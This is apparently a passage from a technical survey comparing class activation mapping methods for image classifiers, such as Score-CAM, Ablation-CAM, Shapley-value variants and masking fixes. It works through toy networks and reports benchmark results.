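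Fu and colleagues express this idea as a condition called sensitivity, under which a map's weight times the sum of its activations should equal the drop in the logit when the map is set to zero. Score-CAM's weight already measures contribution, and the method then multiplies it by the activations. Maps with large activations can therefore add more to the heatmap than their contribution warrants.

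Suppose we multiply one channel's activations by ten and divide the next layer's parameters for that channel by ten. The network still gives every image the same logits. Grad-CAM's heatmap also stays the same, because the slopes are a tenth of what they were, which offsets the larger activations. Score-CAM's masks and weights don't change either, but it multiplies the channel's weight by activations that are now ten times larger. In the earlier example with logits of 6.0, 5.8 and 5.7, doing this to the grass channel would raise both lower cells of the heatmap from below 1 to above 6, far above the dog's 1.56. Versions of Score-CAM that add up the rescaled maps avoid this problem.

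Score-CAM also scores a region of the image rather than a channel. If two channels are active in the same cells, but one raises the logit for "dog" and the other lowers it, their masks are identical and Score-CAM gives them the same weight. Grad-CAM gives them weights of opposite sign when the head is GAP followed by a linear layer. Score-CAM measures how the network responds to the marked pixels, which is reasonable to measure but isn't the contribution of that particular map.

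The argument against gradients is strongest for networks such as VGG-16, where several nonlinear layers follow the target layer. It can also apply to ResNet-50 if the user chooses an earlier target layer, or to any network if the software takes the gradient of a probability. When the network has a GAP head and the target is the last convolutional layer, Score-CAM may still give a better heatmap by some standard, but saturated gradients cannot be the reason.

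### Combining gradients and scores

Some later methods use both scores and gradients. In *FD-CAM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that scores are better at covering several objects of one class, while gradients are better at separating classes. For a picture to which VGG-16 assigned probabilities of 97.12% for dog and 0.68% for cat, Score-CAM's "cat" heatmap was less specific than Grad-CAM's. They reason that altering the image can hardly change a probability that is already tiny, whereas the gradient may still be large. But Wang and colleagues show Score-CAM locating a tiger cat to which VGG-16 gave only 0.2%, so this is not a strict rule.

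FD-CAM obtains its scores by switching channels in the target layer on and off. Many channels respond to similar patterns, so removing just one may barely affect the score. For each channel, FD-CAM therefore forms a group from the 5% of channels with the most similar activation maps, about 26 in VGG-16. It measures how far the class score falls with the group switched off, then measures the score with only the group switched on. The average of these two values is the channel's score $s_k$. FD-CAM rescales $s_k$ and the Grad-CAM weight to the range from 0 to 1, written $\hat s_k$ and $\hat\alpha_k$, and combines them:

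$$\omega_k=\hat\alpha_k\,e^{\hat s_k}-0.5$$

The score can multiply the gradient term by at most 2.72. A channel with the lowest gradient weight gets −0.5 even if its score is the highest of all, so the gradient influences the result more than the score does.

Li and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 with 2,000 ImageNet images. The insertion test reveals the heatmap's highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the class probability rises, while the deletion test removes those pixels first and measures how quickly the probability falls. They also ran a pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007 images, counting how often the highest-scoring point lay inside the box around the labelled object.

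| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5357 | 0.1117 | 0.4240 | 81.20% |
| Score-CAM | 0.5422 | 0.1059 | 0.4363 | 78.46% |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.5502 | 0.1013 | 0.4489 | 58.19% |
| FD-CAM | 0.5534 | 0.1001 | 0.4533 | 83.70% |

FD-CAM's lead over Ablation-CAM is small in the first two tests but large in the pointing game. Grouping the channels seems to matter more than using both signals. A version that only switched channels off, one at a time, reached 0.4176 on the combined measure, below Grad-CAM. Grouping raised this to 0.4376, and adding the switch-on score raised it to 0.4533. Removing the constant 0.5 lowered the result to 0.4393. Li and colleagues chose this constant by experiment and offer no theoretical reason for the formula.

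Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, combine finished heatmaps instead of channel weights. They first set the lowest 10% of Grad-CAM's pixel values to zero to remove background noise. They then mask the image with this heatmap and, separately, with Score-CAM's, and subtract the score of a black image from each result. These differences serve as weights for adding the two heatmaps together. Finally, Fusion-CAM weights the combined heatmap and the original Score-CAM heatmap in the same way, which gives $L_1$ and $L_2$, and merges them pixel by pixel:

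$$L=S\max(L_1,L_2)+(1-S)\frac{L_1+L_2}{2},\qquad S=1-|L_1-L_2|$$

Where the heatmaps agree, the result is close to the higher value, and where they disagree, it moves towards the average. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.78, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.58. The formula uses Score-CAM twice, since the combined heatmap already includes it.

The main test was Average Drop, the average percentage by which the class score falls when the finished heatmap masks the image. On 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, the drop was 13.25% for Fusion-CAM, 20.13% for Score-CAM and 26.32% for Grad-CAM. Simply adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM heatmaps gave a drop of 17.96%, lower than either alone, which suggests that they contain partly different information. But Fusion-CAM chooses its weights by masking the image with a heatmap and measuring the score, which is almost the same operation as the test.

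Fusion-CAM has less of an advantage on the insertion and deletion tests. On a scale of 0 to 100, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 47.86, against 43.77 for Score-CAM and 42.96 for Grad-CAM. XGrad-CAM, which uses only gradients, reached 46.18, and Group-CAM, which masks the image with groups of maps, reached 47.62. On deletion alone, where lower is better, Fusion-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM, at 19.26 against 18.23.

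The same experiments provide a rough check on the saturation argument. If saturation explained Score-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM, that advantage should be largest on VGG-16, because ResNet-50 and MobileNet both have GAP heads. On ImageNet, Score-CAM's lead in Average Drop was 0.9 percentage points on VGG-16, 6.2 on ResNet-50 and 17.0 on MobileNet. On PASCAL VOC, the lead was largest on VGG-16, at 12.0 points, followed by 8.0 on ResNet-50 and 5.0 on MobileNet.

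These leads do not settle the question, because Dekdegue and colleagues may not have used the last convolutional layer. Fu and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM produce the same heatmap at that layer when the network has a GAP head. Yet Dekdegue and colleagues report Average Drops on ResNet-50 of 26.32% for Grad-CAM and 22.53% for XGrad-CAM. They may have used an earlier layer, where gradients can saturate, or the two implementations may have differed in some other way.

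## Keeping one activation map or removing it: Ablation-CAM and Shapley values

Score-CAM measures the importance of an activation map by giving the network only the pixels the map marks. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) uses the opposite procedure, ablation, which removes the map, leaves everything else in place and records how far the score falls. Neither procedure uses gradients, but the two can identify completely different maps as important.

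### The ablation weight

Ablation-CAM runs the network once on the image and stores the activation maps of the target layer. It then replaces one map with zeros, passes the altered stack through the remaining layers and records the new logit, $y_k^c$. The map's weight is the fraction of the original logit that has gone:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{y^c-y_k^c}{y^c}$$

If removing a map lowers the logit for "dog" from 10 to 9, its weight is 0.1. If removing it raises the logit to 10.5, the map was evidence against "dog" and its weight is −0.05. The method then takes the weighted sum of the maps and applies the ReLU. Because weights can be negative, the ReLU has an effect here, unlike in Score-CAM's pseudocode.

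Dividing by a positive logit does not change the displayed heatmap, because the divisor is the same for every map. But the logit of an unlikely class can be negative. Dividing by a negative logit reverses the sign of every weight, so the ReLU keeps the evidence against the class. The plain difference $y^c-y_k^c$ avoids this problem.

Like Score-CAM, the method needs one query per map, although each query covers only the layers after the target layer.

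Score-CAM keeps the pixels that an activation map marks, while Ablation-CAM removes the map's activations. Other methods remove pixels or keep activations. *Poly-CAM* defines a "channel-wise decrease of confidence" as the fall in the class probability when the pixels a map marks are hidden, $f^c(X)-f^c(X\odot(1-H^k))$, with negative values set to zero. FD-CAM's switch-on score, described earlier, keeps a group of activation maps and zeroes the rest.

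| | Alters pixels | Alters activations |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps what the map marks | Score-CAM | FD-CAM's switch-on score |
| Removes what the map marks | *Poly-CAM*'s decrease of confidence | Ablation-CAM |

Altering activations is more specific than masking the image. Hiding a dog's face in the image weakens every channel that responds to the face, while zeroing one activation map leaves the other channels unchanged. Ablation can therefore give different scores to two channels with identical masks, which Score-CAM cannot do.

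### Two toy networks

We can isolate the comparison between keeping a map and removing it by using a target layer with two maps of one cell each. Their activations, $a$ and $b$, both equal 1, and an activation of zero means the map is absent.

The first network outputs $\min(1,a+b)$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used this function to show that ablation can fail in the same way as a gradient. When both inputs are 1, the output is saturated and the gradient is zero. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so ablation also gives each input an importance of zero. Retention gives each input an importance of 1, because the output is 1 with that input alone and 0 when both inputs are zero.

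The second network outputs $\max(0,a+b-1)$, which is a single ReLU with a bias of −1. The output is again 1 when both inputs are present, but either input alone gives 0. Ablation now assigns 1 to each input, and retention assigns 0.

| Measure, for each input | $\min(1,a+b)$: either input is enough | $\max(0,a+b-1)$: both inputs are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Ablation | 0 | 1 |
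| Retention | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first network has redundant inputs, like a classifier that can recognise a dog from either its face or its body. Ablation assigns no importance to either one, although the score would drop sharply if both were missing. Retention assigns importance to both, but the importances add up to 2 while the output is only 1.

The second network produces an output only when all its inputs are present, like a classifier that reports a bicycle only when it detects both wheels and a frame. Retention gives each input a score of zero because no input produces any output alone, while ablation credits each input with the whole output because removing any one of them reduces the output to zero.

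Score-CAM's softmax across channels would hide the failure of retention. Suppose the layer has a third map that doesn't affect the output. Under joint dependence, each map scores 0 on its own, so the softmax gives all three a weight of one third, including the irrelevant one. Under redundancy, the scores are 1, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16.

*Poly-CAM* also proposes adding the score gained by showing a region to the score lost by hiding it. On the toy networks, this sum gives each input an importance of 1 in both cases, so no input is missed, but the importances still add up to twice the output.

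### Where the two measures agree

Ablation and retention differ only if the maps interact. With a global average pooling (GAP) head they do not. Write $\bar A^k$ for the mean of map $k$. Leaving out the constant term, the logit is $y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\bar A^k$, and zeroing map $k$ removes exactly one term from the sum:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{y^c-y_k^c}{y^c}=\frac{w_k^c\,\bar A^k}{y^c}$$

The ablation weight is CAM's weight multiplied by the map's mean activation and divided by the logit. All these numbers are available after the first forward pass, so no further queries are needed. Keeping only map $k$ gives a logit of $w_k^c\bar A^k$, compared with zero for an empty layer, and removing the map from the full layer lowers the logit by the same amount. For ResNet-50, it therefore makes no difference whether a method keeps or removes a map, as long as it alters the activations that GAP averages and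 reads the logit. If Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM disagree on this network, the cause must be that Score-CAM masks input pixels or the way it turns scores into weights.

Cai points out that normalisation and a ReLU usually come between the last convolution and GAP, so "the last convolutional layer" can refer to two different sets of maps. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM coincide on the maps just before GAP, but with the convolution's own output on ResNet-50, their Average Drops were 16.9% and 40.0%. The choice of maps may also explain why Dekdegue and colleagues obtained different results for the two methods.

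The three maps from the earlier example show what the extra factor does. The means of the dog, ball and grass maps are 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Let the linear layer's parameters for "dog" be 3, 1 and −0.5, which gives a logit of 5.25. The ablation weights are then 0.86, 0.24 and −0.10, and the two heatmaps before the ReLU are

$$\text{CAM: }\begin{pmatrix}12&7\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{Ablation-CAM: }\begin{pmatrix}3.43&1.81\\0.67&0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

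After rescaling so that the hottest cell is 1, the upper right cell is 0.58 in CAM and 0.53 in Ablation-CAM, a difference the user would hardly see. But CAM's cells average to the logit and Ablation-CAM's do not, even after multiplying them by the logit to undo the division. Ablation-CAM uses the activations twice, in the weight and in the map. Like Score-CAM's, its heatmap can therefore change when a channel is rescaled without changing the network's logits.

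### How Ablation-CAM performed

Desai and Ramaswamy compared Ablation-CAM with Grad-CAM on ImageNet using Average Drop, which measures how much the model's confidence in a class falls when only the region the heatmap marks is kept. They kept the top 20% of pixels for both methods, so neither could score better by marking a larger area.

| Network | Ablation-CAM (lower is better) | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
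| VGG-16 | 41.5% | 45.2% |
| AlexNet | 76.4% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.0% | 31.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 23.9% | 24.2% |

Ablation-CAM clearly led only on VGG-16 and AlexNet. The other two networks have GAP heads, so by the derivation above their heatmaps should be similar. On VGG-16, the lead widened to 4.5 percentage points with the top 30% of pixels and 5.8 with the top 50%.

Holding the area fixed had a large effect on Grad-CAM++. Its original paper reported a better Average Drop than Grad-CAM's, but Desai and Ramaswamy found an Average Drop of 61.3% on VGG-16 with the top 20% of pixels, far worse than either of the other methods. They attribute the earlier result to Grad-CAM++ heatmaps covering more of the image.

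Ten lay people also compared Ablation-CAM's and Grad-CAM's heatmaps for 250 images. On average, a participant preferred Ablation-CAM for 130.8 images and Grad-CAM for 62.8, and answered "same" for the other 56.4. Participants chose Ablation-CAM in about two thirds of the comparisons where they had a preference. The comparison measures plausibility, since lay people can judge whether a heatmap covers the object but not whether the network used that object.

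In another demonstration, Desai and Ramaswamy altered a photograph imperceptibly so that VGG-16's probability for "boxer" fell from 42% to 0.02%. Ablation-CAM still marked the dog, which they present as robustness. The heatmap usefully shows that the network's activation maps still contained evidence for a boxer. But since it marks the dog both before and after the change, it does not explain why the probability fell.

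Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, compared Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM. They used VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and COCO (everyday scenes with several objects), and tested 1,000 images from each dataset. Besides Average Drop, they measured how much the class probability fell when they hid the area the heatmap marks, where a larger fall is better.

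| Method | Average Drop: ImageNet / VOC / COCO (lower is better) | Drop after hiding: ImageNet / VOC / COCO (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 31.89 / 30.73 / 30.74 | 30.60 / 17.43 / 25.66 |
| Score-CAM | 29.91 / 17.49 / 23.66 | 27.52 / 14.12 / 17.35 |
| Ablation-CAM | 29.41 / 25.49 / 23.99 | 32.52 / 19.42 / 26.75 |

Score-CAM, which keeps regions, did well when the test also kept regions, and was 8 points ahead of Ablation-CAM on PASCAL VOC. When the test removed regions, Ablation-CAM came first on all three datasets and Score-CAM came last, behind even Grad-CAM. Each method's similarity to one of the tests seems to explain part of these results, but not all, because Ablation-CAM was also slightly ahead on ImageNet in the first test. In ten further samples of 1,000 ImageNet images, Jung and Oh found almost no difference in Average Drop, with 28.17% for Ablation-CAM and 28.33%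 for Score-CAM, but a consistent gap after hiding, with 32.00% for Ablation-CAM and 24.81% for Score-CAM.

### The Shapley value

The toy networks suggest a compromise between the two measures. Cooperative game theory has a rule for such cases, the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players who produced it together. Let $v(S)$ be the network's score when only the players in the set $S$ are present, and let $n$ be the number of players in the full set $N$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

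$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Equivalently, suppose the players join an empty group one at a time. The Shapley value of player $i$ is the change in the score when player $i$ joins, averaged over all possible orders.

Retention measures the change when player $i$ arrives first, and ablation measures the change when it arrives last. With two players these are the only possibilities, so the Shapley value is the average of the two changes, which is one half for each input in both toy networks. With 512 activation maps, the first and last positions each have a weight of only 1/512 in the average, and the positions in between make up the rest.

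The main argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has all of the following four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the score with everyone present and the score with nobody present.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Null player: a player who never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if the score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each player's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those two.

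In the toy networks, efficiency requires the attributions of the two inputs to sum to the output of 1, and symmetry requires them to be equal because the inputs are interchangeable. These two axioms are enough to give each input 1/2. Retention and ablation both violate efficiency in these networks.

The exact calculation needs the score of every subset, and 512 maps have $2^{512}$ subsets. Every practical method is therefore an approximation.

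### Three approximations

The methods that bring Shapley values to class activation mapping disagree about who the players are.

| Method | Players | An absent player becomes | Score | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | Channels | Zero | Logit | One backward pass |
| Shap-CAM | Positions | The average activation | Class probability | 10,000 sampled orders |
| ShapleyCAM | Positions | Zero | A mix of logit and log-probability | Two backward passes |

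Jung and Oh's LIFT-CAM treats each whole activation map as a player and uses the map's Shapley value as its weight in the usual sum. It estimates these values with DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network, as a gradient calculation does, but at each ReLU it replaces the slope with the change in the ReLU's output from a reference state divided by the change in its input. In LIFT-CAM's reference state, every activation in the target layer is zero.

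The first toy network can compute its output as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$. Between the reference state and the actual inputs, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The slope at the actual inputs is zero, but DeepLIFT uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input, which is one half, so each input receives one half. In the second network, the ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, which again gives one half. DeepLIFT finds the correct Shapley values in both cases, with about as much computation as a gradient.

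The version of DeepLIFT that LIFT-CAM uses can give values that differ from the Shapley values. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 3 and 2, this version assigns 0 to the larger input and 2 to the smaller, while the Shapley value is 1 for each. They propose a second rule for such cases, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Jung and Oh used the first rule in LIFT-CAM because it is easy to implement.

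To check the accuracy of LIFT-CAM, Jung and Oh averaged over 10,000 random orders per image and treated the result as the true Shapley values. They compared each method's weights with these values by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional. On ImageNet with VGG-16, LIFT-CAM scored 0.980 with one backward pass and Ablation-CAM scored 0.972 with 512 queries, while Grad-CAM scored 0.489 and Score-CAM 0.195. KernelSHAP, a general-purpose sampling method, reached 0.708 with 512 queries and 0.994 with ten times as many. LIFT-CAM's similarity fell to 0.879 when they moved the target layer two layers back, because there were then more ReLUs between it and the output.

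Grad-CAM's low similarity is partly an artefact, because its weight measures importance per unit of activation, whereas a Shapley weight measures the contribution of the whole map. The two sets of weights would differ even on a GAP head, where Grad-CAM's heatmap decomposes the logit exactly. This does not explain Score-CAM's similarity of 0.195, since its weight is also meant to capture a whole contribution. That result suggests that the network's response to a region of pixels is only weakly related to the contribution of the map that marks the region.

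The same experiments indicate roughly how strongly the maps interact. If the maps did not interact, every order of adding them would give the same values. Estimates from single random orders had an average similarity of 0.876 to one another on ImageNet, but only 0.384 on PASCAL VOC and 0.444 on COCO. Ablation measures each map's contribution only when it is added last, so it should be less reliable where interactions are stronger. Its similarity to the Shapley values fell to 0.888 on PASCAL VOC and 0.908 on COCO. On PASCAL VOC, ablation had an Average Drop of 25.49%, compared with 17.15% for LIFT-CAM.

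*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats each position in the target layer as a player, made up of the activations of all channels there. When a player is absent, the average of the activation map replaces it. The Shapley values of the positions form the heatmap directly, so Shap-CAM needs no weighted sum of activation maps. Zheng and colleagues sample 10,000 orders of the players. For VGG-16, with 14 by 14 positions, this takes about two million runs of the later layers per heatmap.

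On 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues report an Average Drop of 28.0%, against 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The 3.5-point gain over Score-CAM is small for nearly 4,000 times as many runs, even though each run is shorter.

If we remove a position by replacing its activations with the channel averages, removing every position leaves the channel means unchanged. A network with GAP therefore gives the "empty" layer the same score as the full one, and by efficiency the Shapley values must add up to zero. A position gets a positive value only if it supports the class more than the average position does, so a region with weak but real evidence gets a negative one.

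ShapleyCAM, which Cai introduced in 2025, also treats positions as players but avoids sampling. It estimates the score of every subset from the slope and curvature of the score at the full set of activations, which gives a formula for the Shapley values. In its basic form, ShapleyCAM weights each map by the average of the resulting coefficients over that map, as Grad-CAM does with slopes. Cai ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50 in 40 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours for Score-CAM.

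ShapleyCAM barely improved on Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50 and the layer before GAP, the Average Drop was 13.85% for ShapleyCAM and 13.84% for Grad-CAM, and the share of images whose class probability rose under the heatmap was 40.17% against 40.05%. This is probably because ReLUs, pooling and linear layers make the logit piecewise linear, so the only curvature comes from the softmax in Cai's score. Both toy networks are also linear around $a=b=1$, so ShapleyCAM's approximation, applied to their outputs, gives the same answers as the gradient, 0 and 1, instead of one half.

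### Whether Shapley weights settle the question

There is some evidence that heatmaps improve as their weights approach the Shapley values. When Jung and Oh raised the number of sampled orders from 1 to 100, the Average Drop fell from 22.93% to 16.71% on PASCAL VOC and from 23.98% to 18.27% on COCO. On ImageNet it fell only from 28.16% to 27.48%.

But the proof that the Shapley value is the only fair rule applies once you choose the players, the score and the meaning of absence, and different choices give different heatmaps. The example with the dog, the ball and the grass has a GAP head, so the exact values are easy to compute. With positions as players and zero for absence, they are 3, 1.75, 0.5 and 0, which is CAM's heatmap divided by the number of cells. Cai proves that this holds in general, so CAM, the oldest method in the family, already shows exact Shapley values. With channels as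 players, the values are 4.5, 1.25 and −0.5, and the heatmap built from them is proportional to Ablation-CAM's. Both sets of values add up to the logit of 5.25.

The second heatmap also loses efficiency, the property that made Shapley values attractive. Efficiency guarantees that the channel weights add up to the logit, but LIFT-CAM then multiplies each weight by its activation map, so the heatmap's cells average 7.81 in this example instead of 5.25. Dividing each weight by its map's mean activation first would correct this, and with a GAP head the result would be CAM again.

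What counts as an absent activation map is also a choice. Eshghi and colleagues list LIFT-CAM's dependence on reference activations as one of its remaining gaps, and Shap-CAM's averages show how much the results can depend on the reference.

The Shapley value is a single number, so it also does not capture a difference that retention and ablation show together. It is one half in both toy networks, although removing one input would not change the output of the first and would eliminate the output of the second. Ablation tests whether a network would still recognise a cow without the grass, while retention tests whether the grass alone would be enough for the network to report a cow.

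## What the masked image shows the network

Score-CAM gives an activation map a high weight if the network gives the image masked with that map a high score. The score measures the map's importance only if the mask reveals the pattern the map responded to and nothing else affects the result. In practice, the mask is blurry and marks only some of the pixels the map depends on. It also doesn't reflect how strongly the map responded, and it makes the rest of the picture unlike any training photograph. Several later methods try to fix one of these faults. Some of their papers report large gains, but the fix isn't always the cause.

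### Coarse masks

Suppose one cell of a 7 by 7 map is active and the rest are zero. In a 224 by 224 image, that cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Linear interpolation to the image's size produces a tent-shaped mask that is 1 at the centre of the block and falls to 0 at the centres of the neighbouring blocks, 32 pixels away. The mask therefore covers 64 by 64 pixels, and about 44% of its total value lies outside the block. If the channel responded only to a dog's eye, the masked image would show the eye and, more dimly, some of the face around it.

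This coarseness matters most for small details. *Predictive and discriminative localization of pathology using high resolution class activation maps* (2021) describes how class activation maps made by enlarging the maps of a single late layer can miss subtle abnormalities in medical images. Earlier layers have finer maps, but *CAMERAS* points out that they are insensitive to the class.

Augmented Score-CAM gets finer detail from several transformed copies of the image. If the photograph shifts by 8 pixels, the grid cells fall on different parts of the dog, so each copy gives slightly different information. *Augmented Grad-CAM* (2020) introduced the technique for gradient-based heatmaps, which computes a coarse heatmap for each copy, then solves an optimisation problem to combine them into one sharper heatmap. To suppress noise, the optimisation penalises total variation, which measures the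 differences between neighbouring pixels.

According to Eshghi and colleagues, Augmented Score-CAM improved on Score-CAM in Average Drop, overlap with the labelled object and human preference, though the last two measure plausibility. The technique sharpens the finished heatmap but leaves each mask as coarse as before. It also takes ten times as many queries, because it runs Score-CAM in full on ten copies of the image.

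Sharper masks would still leave out pixels that the activation map depends on. In VGG-16, a cell of the last convolutional layer corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. But because of the filters and pooling steps before it, its value can depend on a window of 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of the image. In ResNet-50, the window is wider than the image.

A channel might respond to a wheel only when there is a car body above it. The mask keeps the wheel and hides the body, and the network then computes new activation maps from the masked image, in which that channel may no longer respond. The resulting score is based on the wheel alone, even though the wheel and body together produced the original activation map. None of the variants below solves this problem. Ablation-CAM avoids it when computing a weight, because it alters the activation map directly, but its heatmap still assigns that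 weight to the small block of pixels.

### Faint maps and strong maps

Rescaling every mask to the range from 0 to 1 makes a barely active map as strong a mask as a very active one. Take two maps with the same shape, one peaking at 10 and the other at 0.1:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong map | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Faint map | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Mask from either map, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
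| Mask from the strong map, tanh | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mask from the faint map, tanh | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |

After rescaling, the two masked images are identical, so the two maps get the same weight. In the original Score-CAM, the faint map adds only 1% as much to the heatmap as the strong one, but in versions that sum the rescaled maps, both contribute equally.

Multiplying by the original map can cause the opposite fault, because a very strong map can dominate the result with only a modest weight. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) lists among Score-CAM's weaknesses that it may emphasise regions that are highly active but irrelevant to the class.

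Rescaling can also distort the pattern within a map. If a map's values all lie between 9 and 10, rescaling stretches them over the full range and blacks out places where the channel was at nine tenths of its peak. Conversely, a single extreme value makes every other active cell look faint. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this sensitivity to outliers in finished heatmaps, and the same arithmetic applies to masks.

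Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable or Deceptive?*, replaced the rescaling with the hyperbolic tangent, in a method they published the following year as *ScoreCAM++* (2025):

$$\tanh(x)=\frac{e^x-e^{-x}}{e^x+e^{-x}}$$

The function leaves small values almost unchanged and brings large ones close to 1. In the table, the faint map now produces a nearly blank image, so its shape alone can no longer give it a high weight. But the strong map loses most of its contrast, because a cell at a fifth of the peak is almost as bright as the peak. The result also depends on the scale of the activations, so multiplying a channel by ten would change its mask even if the next layer cancelled the scaling.

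ScoreCAM++ applies tanh again to the enlarged maps in the final weighted sum. On 2,000 ImageNet images, the method lowered Average Drop from Score-CAM's 12.75% to 7.28% on VGG-19 and from 8.48% to 4.17% on ResNet-18. The share of images whose class probability rose under the heatmap increased from 26.75% to 38.25% on VGG-19.

Most of this gain probably does not come from better masks. In a separate experiment on VGG-19, Mitra and colleagues measured an Average Drop of 9.76% with tanh in the masks only and 4.28% with tanh in the final sum as well. (The main comparison gives 7.28% for the full method, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.) The sigmoid was the best of the alternatives to tanh they tried, with an Average Drop of 6.04%. For non-negative activations a sigmoid is never below 0.5, so its masks leave the whole picture visible at half strength or more. The sigmoid did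 well on the test even though masks that hide so little can hardly isolate what a map responded to.

A simpler explanation is that tanh flattens the peaks of the finished heatmap, so more of the picture stays bright when the heatmap masks the image. Mitra and colleagues argue against this, pointing out that an augmented version of Grad-CAM++ marked larger regions and still had a worse Average Drop than ScoreCAM++. But when they removed the marked regions and measured how far the logit fell, the augmented Grad-CAM++ came second, with a fall of 9.08 compared with 9.65 for ScoreCAM++ and 7.89 for Score-CAM, as one would expect if marking a larger area helps.

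Unlike Desai and Ramaswamy's evaluation of Ablation-CAM, the ScoreCAM++ evaluation did not hold fixed the area of the image that the heatmap covers. It also included no insertion or deletion tests. The case for ScoreCAM++ therefore rests on Average Drop, two closely related measures and the logit test, all of which can depend on that area.

### What replaces the hidden pixels

Ordinary photographs rarely show an object surrounded by smooth grey, so the grey itself may partly affect the score that a network trained on them gives a masked image. The choice of background matters even when the softmax across channels cancels the baseline score, because the background is part of every masked image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, lists sensitivity to the baseline among Score-CAM's weaknesses.

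Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021), in *Group-CAM*, were concerned about the edge between the visible and hidden regions, which can influence the network in unintended ways. They filled the hidden part with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, $\tilde X$:

$$X'=X\odot M+\tilde X\odot(1-M)$$

The original pixel remains where the mask $M$ is 1, and the blurred pixel replaces it where $M$ is 0. On VGG-19 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Group-CAM had a better insertion score than Score-CAM (56.8 against 55.1) but a worse deletion score (12.3 against 11.5). Group-CAM also merges activation maps into groups, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the blur separately, so it is unknown how much of the insertion gain comes from the blur. Their insertion and deletion tests also used blurred backgrounds, which may favour a method that shows the network blurred images.

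Blurring preserves colours and the rough layout, so a blurred goldfish is still an orange smear in the right place. A uniform background removes the colour but can leave the outline. In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) gave a vision transformer a picture of a goldfish with the fish blanked out and the background kept. The network still assigned "goldfish" a probability of 0.973, apparently because the blank area had the shape of a fish. Score-CAM would therefore have given a map of the background a high weight for "goldfish".

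Xie and colleagues broke up the silhouette with random noise $Z$, added mainly to the hidden pixels, and the probability fell to 0.005. Noise can also lower the score for reasons unrelated to the mask, so they estimated that effect on the unmasked image and added it back:

$$s=f(X\odot M+\epsilon)+\big[f(X)-f(X+\epsilon)\big],\qquad \epsilon=(1-M)\odot Z$$

The probability was 0.998 for the original picture and 0.991 with the noise, so the corrected score was $0.005+0.998-0.991=0.012$. For a mask that kept the fish, the correction barely changed the score, from 0.994 to 0.993.

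The example is strong evidence that a masked image's score can reflect what the mask hides. This effect may be less common in convolutional networks, since Xie and colleagues suspect that transformers are especially good at recognising shapes.

### Averaging over noise or over steps

Two other variants replace the single score of each masked image with an average over several altered versions. *SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise either to the activation map before masking or to the masked image. It repeats this 10 times for most measurements and 35 times for its example pictures, which takes 5,120 or 17,920 queries for VGG-16 instead of 512.

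Their noise had a standard deviation of 2, while ImageNet preprocessing usually gives colour values a standard deviation of about 1. If the noise is added to an image preprocessed this way, it is stronger than the image itself, and the masked images would be even less like the training data.

On 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, Average Drop was 90.07% for Score-CAM, 89.01% for SS-CAM with noise on the map and 90.17% for SS-CAM with noise on the image. With drops this large, the network barely recognised the images masked by the finished heatmaps under any of the methods, so a one-point difference means little. The two versions of SS-CAM preserved more of the class probability than Score-CAM on 49.8% and 47.8% of images. Wang, Naidu and colleagues reported insertion and deletion results for only one photograph. Ten people without training in the field, choosing among six heatmaps, preferred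 the version with noise on the image in 20.6% of their responses and Score-CAM in 14.9%.

Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *IS-CAM*, instead average over steps of masking. They adapted the idea from integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. IS-CAM fades in the masked image over 10 or 15 steps, records the score at each step and uses the mean as the map's weight. (Their printed formula adds each step to the ones before it. With 10 steps, the last image would be 4.5 times as strong as Score-CAM's masked image unless the program rescales it, so the description of a gradual fade is probably the intended one.)

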